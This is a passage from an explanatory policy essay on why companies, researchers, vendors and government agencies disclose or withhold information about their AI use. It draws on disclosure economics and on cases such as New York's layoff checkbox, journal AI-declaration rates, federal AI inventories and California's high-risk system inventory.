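The capacity explanation fits frontier AI companies poorly. If answering the Future of Life Institute's 34 questions took a company 200 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $30,000, which a company that trains frontier models can easily afford. Yet Alibaba and xAI did not answer. Two start-ups, AI21 Labs and Writer, also outscored Google, Meta and OpenAI on the 2025 Transparency Index.

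A rich company's team can still be too busy to reply. Often only a few engineers and lawyers know the answers to detailed questions about a model, and hiring more people doesn't immediately free up their time. But the company chooses what they work on. Downs and colleagues drew the same distinction between what a government can't do and what it doesn't consider worth doing when they pointed out that developed countries could have monitored their fishing fleets.

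Large companies can more easily pay for the staff time, but they may also have more to lose from an honest answer, because they have more valuable trade secrets and are more attractive targets for lawsuits. These opposing effects may be one reason company size predicts disclosure so poorly. A grant would reduce only the cost of staff time, which these companies can already afford.

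## When does reputation encourage disclosure, and when silence?

Even a company that can easily afford to answer has to consider how the answer will affect its reputation. Economists have studied this choice since around 1980, mostly for sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. In their basic model, almost every seller discloses without being required or paid to, because customers will think badly of those that don't. This result depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI.

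### Why everyone but the worst should disclose

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, contain versions of the argument. Suppose 100 companies test their AI systems for safety, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Customers prefer higher scores and can check any score that a company publishes. If nobody publishes, customers know only the average and treat every system as a 50. Every company that scored above 50 would then do better by publishing.

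Customers can now work out that the silent companies scored 50 or less, about 25 on average. A company that scored 45 was happy to be taken for a 50 but doesn't want to be taken for a 25, so it publishes too. Once every company above 25 has done the same, the average for the rest falls to about 12, and more companies publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every company has published except the one with the lowest score, which has nothing to gain by publishing.

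The argument assumes that customers can verify what companies publish, that publishing is free, that every company knows its score, and that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. The first assumption is doubtful for the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, because the institute can't verify the answers and a company could send flattering answers instead of staying silent. Economists later examined what happens when the other three assumptions fail.

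### Why companies stay silent anyway

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds the assumption that disclosing harms a company. If the harm equals a loss of 20 points, perhaps because the test report helps competitors, unravelling stops at 40. Companies that scored above 40 publish. The rest stay silent, and outsiders assume each scored 20, which is their true average. A company that scored exactly 40 does equally well either way, because 40 minus the 20-point harm is also 20.

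In this example, 40 of the 100 companies stay silent even though customers reason perfectly. As the cost of disclosure rises, better companies also stay silent, so silence becomes a weaker sign of trouble. Google describes this kind of cost when it argues that publishing figures for computing power would help its competitors. Verrecchia's company compares the cost with the benefit of a better reputation, whereas Kaplow and Shavell compared the cost of reporting with an expected penalty.

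Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that every company knows its score. Suppose publishing is free again, but 25 of the 100 companies have never run the test and can't prove that they haven't. Their systems are as good as anyone else's on average, so companies with poor scores can hide among them. The 50 companies that ran the test and scored above 33 will publish. The 25 that scored lower will stay silent, as will the 25 that never ran the test. Customers treat every silent company as if it had scored 33, so a company that scored 10 benefits from staying silent.

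Silence protects a company here because customers can't tell whether it has anything to hide. Missing AI inventories created the same doubt.

Customers may also be too trusting. If half of them assumed that silent companies were average, and the other half reasoned correctly, companies that scored below 33 would stay silent even if publishing were free and every company had run the test.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or show nothing, but couldn't lie. The first player earned more if the second guessed a high number, and the second earned more for an accurate guess. According to the theory, the first player should show every number except perhaps 1. In practice, first players showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many second players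 guessed too high when shown nothing. The players who withheld numbers had mostly predicted how the others would react.

People guessed better when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been. Customers of AI companies rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a company left out. A column on VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers interpret silence. Transparency rankings that give no points for missing information do something similar, since readers don't have to interpret the silence themselves.

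### Layoffs that nobody blames on AI

All these models assume that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. With AI, the same fact can reflect well on a company with one audience and badly with another. Investors may welcome the idea that software can do the work of expensive staff, but the staff probably won't. In early 2024, UPS's chief executive said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. Fortune (2024) reports that a spokesperson later said AI was not replacing workers and denied that executives had explicitly linked it to the layoffs.

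New York State requires larger employers to notify it before a mass layoff. In March 2025 its labour department added a box to the form for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" had contributed, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that after about 11 months the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, and none cited AI.

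By May 2026, no employer had yet ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). In December, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) repeated the count of zero for the first year but gave no newer count, so an employer may have ticked the box since May.

The simplest explanation is that AI caused few of these layoffs. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys businesses in New York State and northern New Jersey every August and publishes only the totals. Its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 4% of the service firms using AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% in 2025. No manufacturer reported doing so in either year. The bank had reported a year earlier that the figure for service firms was 10% in 2024, so it varies a lot.

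Such low rates could produce a zero by chance. If AI had contributed to layoffs at 1% of the 162 employers and all of them answered honestly, there would be about a 20% chance that none ticked the box. At 2%, the chance falls to about 4%.

AI-related layoffs were probably more common among these employers than among the surveyed firms, because every employer that files a notice is laying people off, while many surveyed firms laid off nobody. In 2025, 40% of service firms used AI, and 1% of those had made AI-related layoffs, which is 0.4% of all service firms. If one service firm in ten had laid anyone off (a figure assumed for illustration), AI would have played a part at 4% of the firms with layoffs. At that rate, six or seven of New York's 162 employers should have ticked the box. This estimate is rough because 1% of a regional survey may be very few firms, and small layoffs can have different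 causes from mass ones.

Employers are also willing to blame AI elsewhere. Giella cites Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, which attributed 54,694 US cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025. The total for the same months of 2026 was 142,393, or 21% of all cuts. A few large technology companies could account for many of these cuts, and some employers may prefer to blame AI when the real problem is weak sales. Still, it is hard to explain why none of the 750 notices cited AI without some reluctance to report it.

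New York gave employers little reason to overcome that reluctance. The state didn't amend the underlying statute, and the National Law Review notes that employers may not know whether they must answer the question, what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clearer guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Employers risk bad publicity if they tick the box, and can plausibly say they misunderstood if they leave it blank.

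Other rules will provide a comparison. California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The law takes effect in July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* says it leaves the existing penalties unchanged. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act*, a January 2026 bill, would add a question to the state's layoff law about whether AI caused the losses "in whole or in part".

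New York's legislature has passed a different bill that would require annual reports from listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. The governor had not yet signed it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Companies would report the jobs AI had created as well as those it had eliminated, and the labour department would publish an analysis by sector, region and business size. Employers might answer more candidly if they can include good news and don't expect headlines about their own company.

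### Researchers who use AI to write

Academic publishing is a better test of silence because software can look for signs of AI in a paper even if its authors declared none. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. It also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1%) disclosed the use of AI.

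Most of those authors may not have used AI, so the 0.1% figure doesn't measure how often AI users disclose. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* gives a more useful figure from the same research. Among papers whose text suggested AI use, only about 2.5% included a disclosure. Disclosure was rising, from 0.01% of all papers in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. But journal policies seem to have made little difference. The Scientist reports that most papers with suspected AI use didn't disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy.

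The American Association for Cancer Research found a higher rate at its ten journals. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran submissions through an AI detector. It wrongly flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged 23% of abstracts in 2024. The publisher required authors to declare AI use at submission, yet fewer than 25% did so, according to infoDOCKET (2025). In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of abstracts, while authors declared AI use in only 9% of submissions.

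Some of this silence is within the rules. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that many policies exempt simple copy-editing. The detector can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a text or only translated or edited it. The paper also cites evidence that some authors conceal their use of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. An author who removes the traces of a chatbot has presumably thought about disclosure and decided against it.

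Authors may have good reason to worry about how readers will react. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites research in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, and people known to use it were seen as less competent. At the cancer journals, editors were substantially more likely to reject papers with AI-generated text before peer review, though those papers may have been weaker in other ways.

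However, *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that readers trusted research abstracts more when told that an LLM had helped, and often became suspicious when told nothing. The amount of help may explain the conflict. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) describes an experiment in which abstracts written by people and edited by an LLM were rated highest for clarity, while those written entirely by an LLM were rated lowest for quality and trust. Disclosing light editing may therefore leave a researcher's reputation unharmed or even improve it, but disclosing that an LLM wrote the whole paper would damage it.

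Mohapatra and Pruthi also found much more disclosure in computer science. Statements about AI appeared in 40% of papers accepted by the EMNLP 2025 conference and 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Computer scientists may see less shame in using AI, and ICLR had warned that it could reject papers that concealed extensive use.

But the statements mostly covered polishing text and editing code. The 109 computer scientists surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi thought it much more important to disclose the use of AI to invent data, develop theories or propose hypotheses. Polishing may be more common, so this doesn't prove that authors hid the more serious uses. Still, a high disclosure rate can come largely from statements that readers don't much need.

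Dye's model suggests that silence will become less useful as AI spreads. When few authors used AI, a paper without a declaration probably contained none, so users who stayed silent could pass as non-users. By August 2026, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) had reported evidence that AI use was no longer rare in biomedicine. A reader who knows this has little reason to assume that a silent author worked without AI. But if readers assume that everyone uses AI for editing, silence will still conceal much more extensive use.

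### What AI vendors tell the governments they sell to

Companies that sell AI to public bodies have a clearer commercial reason to disclose. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 mostly American public bodies, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about how a product works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Vendors generally have to submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so they also advertise the products.

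Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. They rated each answer's level of disclosure on a three-point scale. Vendors scored best on their products' purpose, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets receiving the top rating. On training data, 22 received the lowest rating. One vendor said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

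Buyers most need facts about performance, but 21 FactSheets gave no results. Of those, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Some vendors reported impressive figures that didn't show whether the product was reliable, such as a 70 to 90% reduction in the time needed to write a report. None of the evaluations used publicly available data, so buyers couldn't easily compare products or repeat the tests.

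The interviews help explain these gaps. One vendor from a small company hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet. Another said that describing its methods would give away its competitive edge, an example of Verrecchia's disclosure cost. Vendors also worried that anything they told a government could reach competitors through a public records request. Some didn't know the answers. A company that builds on an OpenAI model, for instance, may have no information about the model's training data. As in Dye's example, a buyer may struggle to tell whether a vendor lacks the information or is withholding it.

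Coalition membership gives vendors a reason to submit a FactSheet but not to make it informative. The coalition checks mainly whether FactSheets are complete, and many buyers lack the expertise to judge the technical answers. If a vague answer qualifies a vendor for membership and a detailed one might help a competitor, the vendor has good reason to give the vague one. The study had no comparison group of vendors without the incentive, so it can't show how much the incentive raised the number of submissions.

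Some buyers learned more by asking again. One official said a vendor had answered as well as it could because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the request wasn't a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating a FactSheet as the start of a conversation, followed by independent audits or trials. Residents reading the public registry can't insist on these steps the way a city negotiating a contract can.

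### Pressure from investors and campaigners

Outsiders can pressure companies to disclose even if customers don't draw the right conclusions from silence. In *Responding to Public and Private Politics* (2009), Reid and Toffel studied whether large American companies answered the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit that asks companies about climate change on behalf of investors. Companies were more likely to disclose if shareholders had filed environmental resolutions against them, or against other companies in their industry. Threats of state regulation had a similar effect, even when the proposed rules were aimed at other industries.

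Shareholders may have targeted companies that were already likely to give in. That can't so easily explain why companies disclosed more after resolutions against their competitors. However, an industry that attracts resolutions probably attracts journalists and campaigners as well, and their pressure may have caused some of the increase.

More disclosure is not always more informative. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) studied 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. It compared the share of relevant environmental measures that each company reported with the share of the company's environmental damage that those measures covered. For example, a company might look 80% transparent because it reports eight of its ten kinds of pollution, even though those eight cause only 30% of the damage.

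Marquis and colleagues found that more damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. Campaigners already watch an oil company closely and are likely to notice if it reports its office recycling but omits its emissions. A less conspicuous company has a better chance of getting away with it. This scrutiny requires someone outside the company to know roughly what is missing. Analysts can estimate a company's carbon emissions from its industry and size, but they have no such method for estimating how often an AI model misbehaved in private tests.

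### Naming the institutions that stay silent

Trial registration removes much of the doubt that protects silent companies in Dye's model. Researchers usually have to register a clinical trial before it begins, so anyone can see when it should have ended and whether its results are missing. European rules required drug trial sponsors to post results on a public register, normally within a year of completion. In *Compliance with Requirement to Report Results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (2018), Goldacre and colleagues found results for only 49.5% of the 7,274 trials whose results were due.

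Companies had reported 68% of their trials, compared with 11% for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors, even though companies might seem to have more reason to hide a drug's failure. Companies run many trials and usually have staff who handle regulatory paperwork, while a university may leave the job to a researcher who has moved on to another project. Much of the failure to report was therefore probably neglect, which embarrassment can correct more easily than it can a deliberate decision to hide something.

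Goldacre and colleagues also launched a public website that named each sponsor and showed how many of its results were overdue. The following month, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a critical report on missing British trial results. Its chair then wrote to universities and health service trusts with poor records, warning that the committee might question those that failed to improve. British universities posted many overdue results during 2019.

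The website, the report and the letters came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. A comparison with the United States suggests that the website wasn't enough by itself. The same research group had launched a similar tracker there in February 2018, and American law also allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, though the government had not imposed any. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that sponsors had reported results for 41% of trials on time and 64% in total. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. Unlike the American sponsors, British universities also had to consider that members of parliament might ask them to explain themselves in person.

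## How much depends on definitions and on the form?

An agency that has to list its uses of AI must first decide what counts as one, whereas a university that has to post clinical trial results already knows what to post. The agency's total can change a lot when the rules change. NASA's list, for example, grew from 18 uses to 425 in a year. Jennifer Dooren, a NASA spokeswoman, told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research and development uses it used to leave out, after changes to the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 list.

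NASA's 407 extra entries were more than a quarter of that year's growth in the federal inventory. Without NASA, the total would have grown by about 51% instead of 69%. The new entries also made science the most common type of AI use listed in the inventory.

The Department of Energy's total rose in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counted as research. It fell to about 80 in 2024, then rose to 340 in 2025. The department may well have adopted a lot of new AI in 2025, but it probably didn't abandon much of its AI in 2024, so some of these changes are likely to come from differences in how it counted.

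Basic and applied research is exempt from the inventory unless its purpose is to develop an AI application for the agency's own use. That purpose can be hard to determine in a laboratory. A scientist might train a model to find craters in photographs of Mars as exempt research, and months later colleagues might rely on the unchanged software as an everyday tool.

Readers also need to know when the question has changed. The government used to publish its instructions to agencies, but didn't for 2025. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* relies on a copy the outlet obtained.

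### Silence, structure and the meaning of AI

The original inventory rules were unclear about what it meant if an agency reported nothing, which body had to report, and what counted as AI. Lawrence and colleagues identified all three gaps, each of which distorts a different number.

The compliance rate is uncertain because an agency that filed nothing may have had no AI to report. In 2022, 168 agencies had no inventory, and an earlier survey had found about 22 of them using AI. If agencies without AI didn't have to file, the number that broke the rules could be anywhere from about 22 to 168.

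Uncertainty about which body must report mainly makes it hard to tell which bodies an inventory covers. The commerce department's inventory, for instance, listed uses from only five agencies. The Census Bureau, another part of the department, wasn't among them, and a reader can't tell whether it had no AI or had ignored a request for entries.

Shared projects also make it harder to judge which agencies complied. Some of the Geological Survey's entries seemed to describe work with the Fish and Wildlife Service, which listed nothing itself. Lawrence and colleagues counted the Fish and Wildlife Service as non-compliant, although the public could read about some of its AI in the Survey's entries.

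The definition of AI affects the number of entries. The legal definition covered any artificial system that improves by learning from data, but research and AI inside common commercial products were exempt. One careful official could list a spam filter while another left it out. Disagreement about definitions can also stop an inventory from starting. Lawrence and colleagues note that a New York City task force on automated decisions broke up largely because its members couldn't agree on what an automated decision system was.

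Vague rules also take more work to comply with, because every agency has to work out for itself what they require. Precise rules may not be enough to make agencies act, though. In the two executive orders that Lawrence and colleagues studied, agencies carried out a higher share of the requirements that named a specific product and a deadline than of the others. But they carried out none of the four requirements with deadlines in the AI in Government Act.

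The White House closed some of the gaps with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo that kept the inventories going under Trump. The memo excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and makes clear that no system is too simple to count. An agency with no AI must either publish a compliance plan or post a written statement that it has no AI.

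### The "principal basis" test

Definitions matter most when a label brings extra work. The high-impact label, for example, requires safeguards such as testing and appeals. Under Biden, the equivalent label applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Under Trump, the high-impact label applies only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety.

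Suppose a model flags suspicious benefit claims and a caseworker investigates them. The flag influences who is investigated, but the agency could argue that the caseworker's findings, not the flag, are the principal basis for stopping a payment.

High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 inventory, compared with 16.5% for the equivalent Biden-era categories in 2024. NASA accounts for more than a third of this drop because its hundreds of research entries made the inventory longer but included only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 figure would be about 14%.

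To estimate the effect of the new test more directly, Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries that appeared in both years. Of the 207 that agencies had labelled risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 (15%) lost it. Agencies said more than half of those 32 were no longer high-impact because the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Nine were law enforcement systems at the Department of Justice. Eight other entries gained the label. The new wording therefore changed some labels, but most of the risky systems kept theirs.

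Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who can receive benefits. They can overturn the presumption by giving their chief AI officer a written explanation. FedScoop reports that agencies judged 110 systems not to be high-impact after all. If all 110 had counted as high-impact, high-impact systems would have made up about 15% of the 2025 inventory.

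Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies had relied on the principal basis test, which she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, the former Biden adviser, thought the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She suggested it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

The test doesn't exempt a system just because a person signs off on its output. In August 2026, the director of the government's personnel office applied the test to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), calling it "functional, not formal". In his office's view, a tool that screens résumés is usually not high-impact if an official independently reviews each application and bases the decision on that review, but it is high-impact if officials simply approve what the tool suggests.

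This interpretation is sensible, but it makes the label depend on how carefully people do their jobs. Two agencies could use identical software and label it differently, as employers can under New York City's hiring law. The inventory doesn't show outsiders which agency's officials actually read the applications.

### Correction or avoidance?

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives examples of the changes that agencies made to their inventories around the deadline for these safeguards, 3 April 2026:

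- The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.
- The Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a system that manages records.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs reclassified four deployed systems as retired or not yet deployed, which exempted them from the safeguards.
- The State Department retired a high-impact pilot, although a spokesperson said that none of its AI uses had been decommissioned.

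Some of these changes look like honest corrections. An office assistant such as Copilot usually drafts emails and summarises documents, so the laboratory may have been overcautious when it first applied the label. Retiring a system that lacks safeguards is also what the rule was meant to achieve. And some officials seem to have been confused. At Los Alamos, another Energy laboratory, a document search tool had a waiver from one of the safeguards, though it didn't need one because the department had labelled it not high-impact.

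The timing alone can't show whether an agency was avoiding the rules, because a deadline also prompts honest officials to check their lists. Better evidence would come from records and from how staff use the system:

| Evidence | Points to correction | Points to avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | Describes how officials make the decision | Repeats the words of the exemption |
| Daily use | Staff check the original records | Staff approve outputs within seconds |
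| Similar systems | Other agencies use the same label | Other agencies call them high-impact |
| Retired systems | Usage logs stop | Staff keep using the tool under another name |

How often staff overrule a system is harder to interpret, since they would rarely need to overrule an accurate one. An auditor could add some wrong recommendations to a test batch and see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers miss most of the errors, the AI is probably making the decision, even if the inventory entry lists human review.

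Brookings found that officials removed four times as many labels as they added. That ratio is also ambiguous, because even honest officials would have removed more labels than they added after the government narrowed the test.

The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that Dutch public bodies also have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because high-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions under European law. The organisations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". Many of these labels may have been right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal processes and did not directly affect the public. But the organisations said they hadn't weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of their systems, so many of the labels may have been based on little analysis.

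### What counts as a disengagement?

If a key term is vague, companies' reports may not be comparable, even when every company reports something. From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements", meaning occasions when the technology failed and the autonomous mode switched off, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule didn't clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation".

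A driver who takes over because a cyclist looks unsteady can't know what the car would have done. The company then has to decide whether the takeover was necessary for safety. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some manufacturers did not report takeovers they considered unnecessary.

Suppose two companies each test the same model of car for 100,000 miles, and the drivers in each fleet take control 50 times, 10 times after a clear failure and 40 times as a precaution. If one company reports all 50 takeovers and the other reports only the 10 that followed a failure, the second company's cars look five times as reliable.

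Even the regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), was inconsistent about what the rule covered. The rule's definition covered only failures and takeovers that safety required, but in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for dropping the reports, the DMV said the rule had required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

A common definition would not have made the companies fully comparable. They tested on different roads, and drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car, even if its software hasn't improved. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that data can be accurate and useful for monitoring one company but still mislead people who use it to rank several.

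Follow-up questions sometimes clarified companies' reports. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that companies gave confusing reasons for disengagements. Waymo, for instance, often cited "perception discrepancies". When the DMV asked for an explanation, Waymo said the term meant part of the car's perception system, such as a camera, had failed to detect an object correctly.

The new rules rely more on events that instruments can measure. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a DMV announcement, describes one such event, hard braking. During testing, a company must report when a car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Two honest companies with the same braking data should therefore report the same events.

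Companies must also report when a test driver takes over after a system failure, and deciding which takeovers qualify still requires some judgement. The industry had asked for this measure to replace disengagements, arguing that the old rule produced too many reports of routine events.

### A question that is harder to misread

"List your organisation's uses of AI" leaves open nearly everything that confused American agencies. A government that mainly wants to know about AI in decisions about people could ask this instead:

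| Part of the question | Wording |
|---|---|
| What to list | Every AI product that gave staff a score, ranking, summary or recommendation about a named person before they decided on that person's benefits, job, licence or medical care |
| Meaning of AI | Software that learned from data, including chatbots, but not software that only follows rules written by people |
| Unit | One entry per product for each type of decision, with a separate answer from every office on the attached list |
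| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2026, including products no longer in use |
| Threshold | At least 20 real cases during the year, including cases in pilots |
| Examples to include | A chatbot that summarises benefit claims; a tool that ranks job applicants, even if a manager makes the final choice |
| Examples to leave out | A spelling checker; a research model whose results no decision-maker saw |
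| Nothing to report | Write "none", and name the person who checked and the records they searched |

Because nil returns are compulsory, a missing reply can't be mistaken for having nothing to report, and the list of offices prevents one enthusiastic laboratory from answering for a whole department. Following Friedler's suggestion, officials are asked whether AI played a part in the decision, not whether it was the principal basis. They report facts about how they use a product, and the government later decides which products are high-impact. Officials therefore have less reason to choose a convenient label, although they could still leave out a fact.

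When the wording has to change, the government could ask for one year's answers under both the old and new versions. If NASA had marked the entries it would have left out under the 2024 rules, readers could have seen how much of its increase came from the change in reporting.

### What precision costs

With a sharp threshold, people know exactly what to avoid. An office that doesn't want to list a product could stop using it after 19 cases, or divide 30 cases between two similar products. It could also tell staff to record a provisional decision before they look at the AI's recommendation. California's braking rule has similar gaps, since it doesn't require a report when a car brakes at 4.9 metres per second squared or makes an emergency stop on a street with a 25 mph limit.

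A government can make this kind of avoidance easier to see by asking how many products fell just below the threshold or under each exemption. The American inventory has a separate category for the 110 systems that agencies judged not to be high-impact. Without it, the public could not have told them apart from other low-risk entries.

Precise wording also goes out of date. Congress exempted AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors, in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. An OMB official said at a FedScoop event that by 2025, more than three-quarters of the major federal agencies had given a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An exemption that once covered minor features could now cover some of the government's most widely used AI, although some agencies now list commercial AI products in a separate inventory.

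Updating a precise rule can be slow. California's DMV published the first draft of its new autonomous vehicle rules in August 2024 and finished them 20 months later, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). An open question at the end of a form, asking about any other AI that affects the public, could identify new uses in the meantime. The answers would be hard to count or compare, but they could help the government decide what to ask about more precisely the following year.

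## How accurate are the answers that arrive?

A clear question makes honest mistakes less likely, but agencies can still answer it incorrectly. When California first surveyed its agencies about high-risk automated systems, almost all replied and none listed any. A second survey a year later found some of the systems the first had missed.

### California's empty inventory

A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. The law covers tools that "assist or replace" human decisions with serious effects on people, including decisions about housing, education, jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice. A tool that only produces a score or a recommendation can count as high-risk.

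For the 2024 inventory, the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies and reminded them every week until the deadline and once after it. Of these, 198 (97%) responded, including all 140 executive departments. The six that didn't respond included the state's summer school for the arts and its historical records board, but also the Secretary of State and two California State University campuses.

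CalMatters (2025), a news outlet that covers the state government, named two departments that had reported nothing even though they were publicly known to have used such tools. The corrections department uses tools including COMPAS to give prisoners scores that predict whether they will reoffend. The employment department had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters before it paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people at the end of 2020. About 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate.

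Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves and that he knew only what they reported. He said his office doesn't know whether staff use a system even when their department has a contract for it. Researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson write in *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* that they requested the data behind the inventory and received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency. They found no evidence that the technology department had followed up.

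The empty list also conflicted with the legislature's estimates. Its staff had expected that a bill requiring agencies to assess the risks of similar systems would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat couldn't fully explain the difference but suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems. This is possible, although the law requires the state to list proposed systems as well as those in use.

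### The second survey

The next inventory, which the state published in June 2026, listed six systems in use:

| Agency | System | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | COMPAS | Scores prisoners' needs to help choose rehabilitation programmes |
| Corrections | California Static Risk Assessment | Predicts whether someone will face a felony arrest within three years of release |
| Corrections | Parole tracking system | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole |
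| State University | Proctorio | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| State University | Turnitin's AI detector | Estimates whether students used AI to write their work |
| Employment | Thomson Reuters fraud tool | Rates unemployment claims by risk of fraud |

It also included a tool in development to check whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and an abandoned university trial of a chatbot that screened job applications.

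KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, so its first answer was wrong by the standard it applied a year later. It is less clear whether the employment department's first answer was wrong, because the department refused to tell CalMatters in 2025 whether it still used the fraud tool, saying the information could help criminals.

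A better response rate can't explain the change, since both departments had answered the first survey. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* covers 182 agencies instead of 204. The number is lower mainly because the state counted the university once instead of 24 times. Of the 182, 175 responded and the technology department excused the other seven, mostly because another agency had answered for them or the law didn't apply. By the visibility formula, the first inventory had failed on coverage.

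KPBS reports that the technology department credited its more thorough evaluation of the answers, including meetings with agencies. However, the department describes interviewing only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. An interview could confirm the entry or lead the agency to withdraw it, but couldn't explain why the agency had reported it.

Other changes may have mattered more. Agencies could now add a system after the original deadline. The university also gave one answer for all its campuses, and a central office may have known about software that individual campuses had overlooked or thought harmless. Publicity is another plausible cause, since the two departments CalMatters had named accounted for four of the six systems in use. The procedures and the publicity changed in the same year, so their effects are hard to separate.

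Six agencies withdrew seven systems after deciding that the systems didn't meet the legal definition. Eight entries remained, so agencies had reported at least 15 systems and withdrew nearly half. Most of their reasons seem sound. The transport department had listed two tools for general traffic research, and the California Science Center had listed a system whose automated features were switched off.

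In one follow-up question, which resembles the federal "principal basis" test, the technology department asked whether staff used a simple output to make an immediate decision or considered a more complex one as part of a wider review. The state law covers tools that merely assist a decision, so a strict reading of this question could exclude systems that belong on the list. The department evidently didn't read it that strictly, because it kept COMPAS on the list even though staff can overrule it.

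A more serious weakness is that the department apparently didn't check the agencies that reported nothing. Questioning only the agencies that report a system can remove mistaken entries but not find missing ones. It also gives officials a reason to report nothing, because listing a system leads to an interview and several pages of public explanation.

Copeland and Glaberson think two more systems belong in the inventory. One assesses disabled people's need for care at home, and the other sorts people by risk within Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes. If both qualify, the inventory covers at most six of eight systems in use. The agencies may have legal grounds for omitting them, but the public can't judge those grounds because the state publishes reasons only for entries that agencies withdrew.

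### What federal auditors checked

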